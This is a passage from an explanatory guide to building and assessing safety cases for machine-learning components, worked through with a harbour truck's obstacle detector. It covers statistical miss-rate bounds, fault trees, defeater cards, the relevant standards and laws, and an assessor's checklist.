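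The team wants to claim 0.10%, which requires 900 more tests, so the safety case should also include a plan for those tests, broken down by condition. If the detector passes them all, the bound falls to 0.10% for the stated mix and 0.13% for the wettest winter in the archive. Passing another 120 wet-night tests would keep the bound at 0.10% even in that winter, as long as no other condition became more common than planned.

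The plan must also state what happens if the detector misses an obstacle. Even a detector that misses 0.05% of obstacles in every condition has a 36% chance of at least one miss in 900 tests. One miss would leave the bound at about 0.16%. If the team retrains the detector instead, the test count starts again from zero.

The first row is harder to fill in for a service built on someone else's language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. The operator then needs either a fixed version of the model or a claim that expires with every update.

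### From "the truck is safe" to a number

Many safety cases use a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, an argument as the rule that connects the claim to what is already known, and evidence as the material that establishes the facts. A *side-claim* states why a step in the argument is valid.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* provides a template that leads from a whole system to a bound on a classifier's pmi. Applied to the truck, it runs as follows:

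1. The top claim is that the truck is acceptably safe. This is too vague to test, so the template replaces it with the claim that the truck meets all its safety requirements. A side-claim states that the requirements are complete and valid.
2. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, turns the requirements for the truck into a limit for each component. The side-claim is that the tree is adequate.
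3. The claim that the detector is safe enough splits into four claims: it classifies an object correctly, locates it, does so in time, and keeps track of it.
4. The claim about classification becomes a number: the pmi is below the required value at a stated confidence. Only safety-related errors count, and an input is the frame in which an object first comes into view, so that inputs can be treated as independent.
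5. Evidence supports the number through the paper's four-step calculation over cells. Every modelling assumption becomes a side-claim.

For the harbour claim, the last step would instead use the bound for differing mixes, with the test records as evidence and the assumptions in the table as side-claims.

The fault tree shows why the required value matters. Suppose 40 trucks each meet four obstacles an hour for 5,000 hours a year, a total of 800,000 encounters. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the detector misses 800 of them. If the laser scanner fails to stop the truck in 1% of those cases, there are eight collisions a year. At a miss rate of 0.5%, there are 40. The 1% must be the scanner's failure rate *when the detector has missed*. That may be much higher than its usual rate, since laser scanners also perform poorly in fog and heavy rain, as Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) note in *Dataset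 Safety in Autonomous Driving*.

An assessor has to ask for evidence for each side-claim, just as for the main claim, because writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. For example, one of the template's side-claims covers the majority-vote labels that probably made the paper's own estimates too low.

### Recording reasons the claim could be false

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, each of which could affect the harbour claim:

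- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason why the claim itself might be false, such as a report that the detector often misses workers in reflective clothing.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as labellers who saw the detector's boxes before they labelled.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, such as applying a miss rate from drizzle to a winter with sleet. The tests may be perfectly accurate and still not support the conclusion.

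*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic, documented search for defeaters, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. One way to search is to write a *countercase*, a full argument that the top claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this approach, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until the assessor refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. Any probability attached to those claims is meaningless until then.

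In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form for recording defeaters. The card records the affected claim, the source and severity of the doubt, the people or tools that raised it, the events that trigger it, the part of the system concerned, the remedy, and the risk that remains after the remedy. It also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

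For the harbour, a card on reflective clothing would record the assumption that miss rates within each condition stay the same. If people in such clothing make up 5% of winter encounters, the remedy is 30 failure-free tests with them to support the 0.50% claim, or 150 to support 0.10%. Until those tests are done, the card's status is "open" and the team can't use the 0.50% claim.

A completed card can still contain weak reasoning. In an example by Gohar and colleagues, a drone's collision-avoidance system becomes unreliable when its sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter or a partly hidden object. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which helps with glare but not with radar clutter. The card does list the failure of several sensors as a remaining risk, with the status "open". Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where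 a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. They have tried the cards on a few systems but have not yet studied how other users fill them in.

### What standards and laws require

Of the documents below, only IEC 61508 sets limits on the failure rate.

| Document | Requirements for data and monitoring | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (functional safety in general) | Test data that match operational demands, for its simple statistical bound | Yes, by safety integrity level |
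| ISO 21448 (road vehicles, hazards without a fault) | Validation before release and monitoring afterwards | The manufacturer sets a target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Representative, complete and independent datasets; checks for drift | Assumes that a target exists |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | A safety case, with performance indicators tracked in service | The developer sets thresholds |
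| EU AI Act | Representative data; monitoring after sale | None |
| US medical-device principles | Data that represent the intended patients; monitoring in use | None |

For a function needed at most once a year, IEC 61508 limits the probability of dangerous failure per demand, from 10% at the lowest integrity level to 0.01% at the highest. For functions needed more often, it limits the rate of dangerous failures, from one in 100,000 hours to one in 100 million. The truck is in the second group because it has four encounters an hour. At that frequency, a miss rate of 0.1% means one miss every 250 hours, which is 400 times the rate allowed at the lowest level. If the scanner stops the truck in 99% of those cases and every remaining miss counts as dangerous, the rate is still four times that limit.

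The revision of IEC 61508 covers Part 3, on software, and the guidance on statistical testing in Part 7. IEC lists the final draft of Part 3 as received or registered on 1 June 2026. IEC has added requirements on regression testing to Part 3 and moved the guidance on "data driven systems" to a separate annex. In the 2010 edition, that term means software adapted to a particular application through configuration data, not machine learning.

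Guidance written for AI is less advanced. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. The proposed scope of the guidance includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and the truck's laser scanner would be one of these.

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most detailed requirements for data. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of violations. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle drives at night, and consecutive video frames split between the training and test sets are not independent. Developers should also use weaknesses found in operation to set new requirements, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has derived a target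 error rate for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no one has done so for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. ISO (2024) also restricts the document to series-production road vehicles, so it may not cover a harbour truck.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but Levy and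 Perl point out that the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk in numbers.

The medical-device principles, which the US Food and Drug Administration published with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2021, also describe good practice without setting a threshold.

### The assessor's checks

An assessor who receives a claim can work through these checks in order, since failing an early one can make the later calculations pointless.

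1. **Compare the claim with the system in service.** The sign of trouble is a release or camera that has changed since the tests, or a claim with no stated profile or definition of failure.
2. **Trace the profile to its source.** Frequencies that match the training or test set were probably copied from it. A winter profile with 70% dry days and 3% wet nights is the developers' mix, and it would turn the 0.50% bound into 0.10%. Equal shares for every class are also suspicious, because developers often balance their data.
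3. **Look for overlap between training and test data.** Trouble shows as the same shifts, places or near-identical images in both. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two driving datasets that revisited the same locations in training and testing, where measured performance dropped significantly once the locations were kept apart.
4. **Find out who or what produced the labels.** Labels that started as the output of the model under test will hide its mistakes. If the labellers catch only 80% of planted misses, the harbour bound rises from 0.50% to 0.62%.
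5. **Divide each class's frequency by its number of tests.** The largest ratio determines the bound, so a class with few tests is a warning, and so is a class that has disappeared into a larger one. If the harbour team merged wet and dry nights, the bound would fall from 0.50% to 0.27% without any new evidence.
6. **Recalculate the result.** Errors occur even in published examples, such as the seasonal driving calculation whose "lowest possible" confidence was too high. A quick test is that no profile can give a 95% bound below about 3/N from N failure-free tests. A lower figure must rest on prior knowledge.
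7. **Vary the prior.** If a modest change overturns the claim, the prior is carrying the result. In the harbour's claim based on 830 tests, 90% prior confidence leads to 95% afterwards, but 60% leads to only 76%. The assessor should also check that no test results count twice, once in the prior and once as new evidence.
8. **Read the defeaters.** A list with no open or residual doubts suggests a superficial search. So does a defeater that the team closed without new evidence or a change to the system.
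9. **Test the conditions under which the claim lapses.** Each needs a measurement and a person with the authority to act on it. The harbour's limit on wet nights is useless if nobody counts encounters by condition. The assessor can replay last winter's log through the monitor and see whether the alarm reaches that person.
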